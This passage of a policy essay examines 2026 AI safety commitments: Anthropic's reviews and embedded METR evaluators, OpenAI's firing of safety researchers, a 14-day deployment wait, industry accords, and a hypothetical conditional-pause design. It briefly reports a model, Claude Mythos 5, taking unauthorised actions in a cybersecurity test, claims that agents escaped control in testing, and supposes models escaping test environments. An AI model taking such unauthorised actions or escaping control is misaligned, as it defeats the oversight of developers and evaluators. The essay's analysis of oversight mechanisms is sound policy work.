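In a full review, the reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company can withhold material from them only for legal reasons. The reviewers can publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information, and they judge whether the company has removed too much from the public version.

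The main weakness of the reviews is that they usually come too late to stop the release of the models they examine. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and most of the models in the report are already in use. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and a review can still influence their next decision.

The August report shows why outsiders still need to see the private version. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

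A doubling of the rate of AI progress is one way for Anthropic's models to count as highly capable. Once they do, the outside review becomes compulsory, and Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead can take effect. A reader of the public report would have thought this point was further away than Anthropic did.

In November, METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate did not settle whether Anthropic's definition had been met. The definition also requires that AI plausibly caused most of the increase and that the trend seems likely to speed up further. Because the evidence is so close to the threshold, it matters who decides, and the policy leaves that decision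 to Anthropic.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to report incidents, check that companies keep their safety commitments, and examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had desks and company equipment, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

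Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports. But it can remove information that falls into agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. For the November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, it could remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

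That assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, which partly answers Karpf's worry that evaluators will depend on the company's money. Anthropic did supply free use of its models. The small team is a bigger limitation, since a few people cannot watch everything a large company does.

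Evaluators need consistent methods as well as access. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. She also said that evaluators who test only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

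Anthropic could still end METR's access at any time. The company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A legal right of entry would protect evaluators' access more thoroughly than any promise from the company.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Altman promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Four weeks later, a dispute raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff could talk to the evaluators.

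On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

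The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody can decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Both could be partly true, because an employee whose job includes talking to METR can still tell METR something that company rules forbid. Either way, the dismissals could lead other staff to say nothing if they are unsure what they are allowed to share.

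This matters because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Suppose six employees know that Alder is secretly training a model during a pause, and each independently has a 30% chance of telling the evaluator. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

If a dismissal makes them more cautious and each has only a 10% chance of speaking up, the figure falls to 47%, just below the 50% chance of detection needed to deter cheating in the earlier two-company example.

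A company can reduce this problem by writing down what its employees may tell evaluators and requiring the evaluators to keep that information confidential. Ideally, employees could share anything relevant to safety, because telling an evaluator bound by confidentiality would not count as a leak. Anthropic's policy already bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and lets staff report breaches anonymously. Neither rule specifies exactly what an employee may tell METR.

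### What Anthropic's 14-day limit covers

On 30 November, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a post by Häggström (2026), gives the wording.

This wording doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the new model during the wait, using it for safety research or continuing capabilities research with older models. It also leaves unclear whether the frontier is Anthropic's own or the industry's, and which of several stages marks the end of training, so the company has to decide. If Anthropic improved a model through ten small updates and judged that none of them advanced the frontier by itself, the wait might never begin.

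The limit also has less effect if Anthropic would have waited anyway. If safety tests normally keep a new model out of research for ten days, the promise delays its use there by only four more days.

Häggström finds the limit wholly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when it should stop the car. He supposes that the most dangerous capabilities are six generations of Anthropic's models away when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days.

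Amodei's proposed law would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Lifland's median estimates are that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delays would be shorter if companies could exempt small improvements.

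This promise is limited, but it is one of the easiest of 2026 to check. Anthropic's policy sets a goal of keeping central logs of all its critical AI development work. An embedded evaluator with access to those logs could see when training ended and which model researchers used on each of the next 14 days.

### Anthropic's statement that it would pause with others

In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, because an expectation can turn out wrong without Anthropic breaking its word. Anthropic also did not specify which developers would have to join or what would count as verification.

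Two conditional promises to pause may change nothing. If two companies each say "I will pause if you do", both can keep their word by pausing, but they can also keep it by never pausing, since neither condition is then met. They need a common signal to stop. Anthropic recognised this, writing that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

OpenAI's proposal has similar gaps. In November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh points out that they didn't specify a waiting period, any enforcement or a role for government.

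By then Amodei was describing a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a unilateral promise that only a change in Anthropic's own beliefs would trigger. It is also in some tension with the company's argument in February that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

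Anthropic has been more willing to pause training than to say in advance when it would do so. In late summer it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, reported on 2 September). The pause followed two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Rivals could have matched the pause only if they had known about it at the time.

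### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The White House accord covers more of the leading American companies than any other promise of 2026, and it now has deadlines. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

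The deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments because anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the standards. Until the standards arrive, an auditor can check only whether a company follows its own rules, which it may have written loosely. Each company also chooses its auditor, so it may prefer a lenient one.

The accord will change some companies more than others. Anthropic may have to do little more, because it already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. The changes would be much larger at a company that has never let outsiders examine its unreleased models, and the accord will achieve the most if such a company's auditor gets the kind of access METR has.

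On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and its membership is less useful because the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

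Shared alerts could still be valuable. If Alder's model learns to escape its test environment, Birch can check whether its own model can do the same. Neither company has to slow down or wait for its rivals to sign. The testing promise is much weaker, because a signer can decide that testing is not appropriate.

### A design for a conditional pause

Companies could combine the better parts of these promises into a pause that no company has to keep alone for long. In this hypothetical version, Alder, Birch and two other companies take part, and together they have the four most capable models.

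| Part | Terms | Objection that it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An auditor confirms that a participant's model has broken into another organisation's computers during training or testing | Immature science |
| Verifier | Evaluators inside all four companies inspect computing records and publish a yes or no on whether each has stopped | Competition, because rivals can trust the pause |
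| Matching condition | The company whose model caused the incident stops at once. It may resume after 14 days if the other three have not also stopped | Competition, because nobody stops alone for long |
| End date | The pause ends when the auditor confirms that the developer has fixed the fault, and after 12 weeks at the latest | Liability and immature science |
| Legal cover | A statute requires the four companies to follow these rules and fines any that do not | Antitrust law |

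During the pause, each company would stop its large training runs and stop using its newest models in capabilities research. Stopping only new pretraining would achieve much less, as Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggests.

The trigger is an event that people can investigate, so, like an audit or a waiting period, it doesn't require measuring how dangerous a model is. The event has to be fairly serious. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and a separate 14-day pause for each would add up to more than three years. A model that could help someone build a weapon but had never attacked anything would not set off the trigger, so the scientific objection still applies to dangers that give no warning.

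A joint pause discourages companies from reporting incidents, because all four lose money when anyone reports one. Birch might hear about a break-in at Alder and keep quiet to avoid having to pause too. The evaluators therefore need a duty to report incidents directly to the auditor, and employees who tell the evaluators about incidents need protection.

Suppose the evaluators inspect the computing records for a random 10% of the days in the pause. If Alder secretly trains on 14 days, their chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. If it trains on only five days, the chance is about 41%, so they might need more inspections to deter short violations. They would also have to inspect promptly, because if they caught Alder after the pause, it would still have its head start.

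The fine has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If 14 days of secret training are worth $400 million to Alder and it has a 77% chance of being caught, the fine must be at least about $520 million. The $1 million maximum in California's SB 53 would make almost no difference.

The matching condition limits what a careful company can lose. If Alder stops and nobody follows, it loses 14 days, or less than a sixth of a three-month lead. If each of the three other companies has an independent 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them do is 0.9³, or about 73%. With seven other companies, it would be about 48%. A small group makes a pause easier to start, but leaves out developers who may soon catch up.

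A fixed end date limits the time companies can lose to a false alarm. If the trigger fires by mistake once a year and the auditor clears the model in three weeks, the companies lose about 6% of the year. Investors, customers and courts also know exactly how long the promise lasts. But twelve weeks may be only long enough to repair a known fault, and the years of slowdown that Lifland wants would need a different agreement.

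The statute would remove the antitrust problem within the United States. Without a statute, each company could sign a separate contract with the auditor, as in the mutual-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*. The companies could submit that plan to the Justice Department for a business review, but customers could still sue. The fine would also be harder to defend, since a court might see it as rivals punishing a member that broke the agreement.

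The statute could also protect companies from lawsuits by customers and investors over products delayed by a pause, but it should not protect them from lawsuits by people whom a model harms. Otherwise Alder could escape responsibility for a break-in by pausing the next day. Companies would therefore still face some liability, and the auditor's finding might help the victims' case. The statute would bind even a company that would refuse a voluntary commitment because of this risk.

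Competition from abroad is harder to address through the design of a promise. Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind the best public closed models. If Chinese developers kept the same pace, a full 12-week pause would use up most of that lead, although the American companies might still have stronger unreleased models. They could accept one such pause more easily than several in a row, unless chip controls slowed Chinese developers or those developers agreed to stop too.
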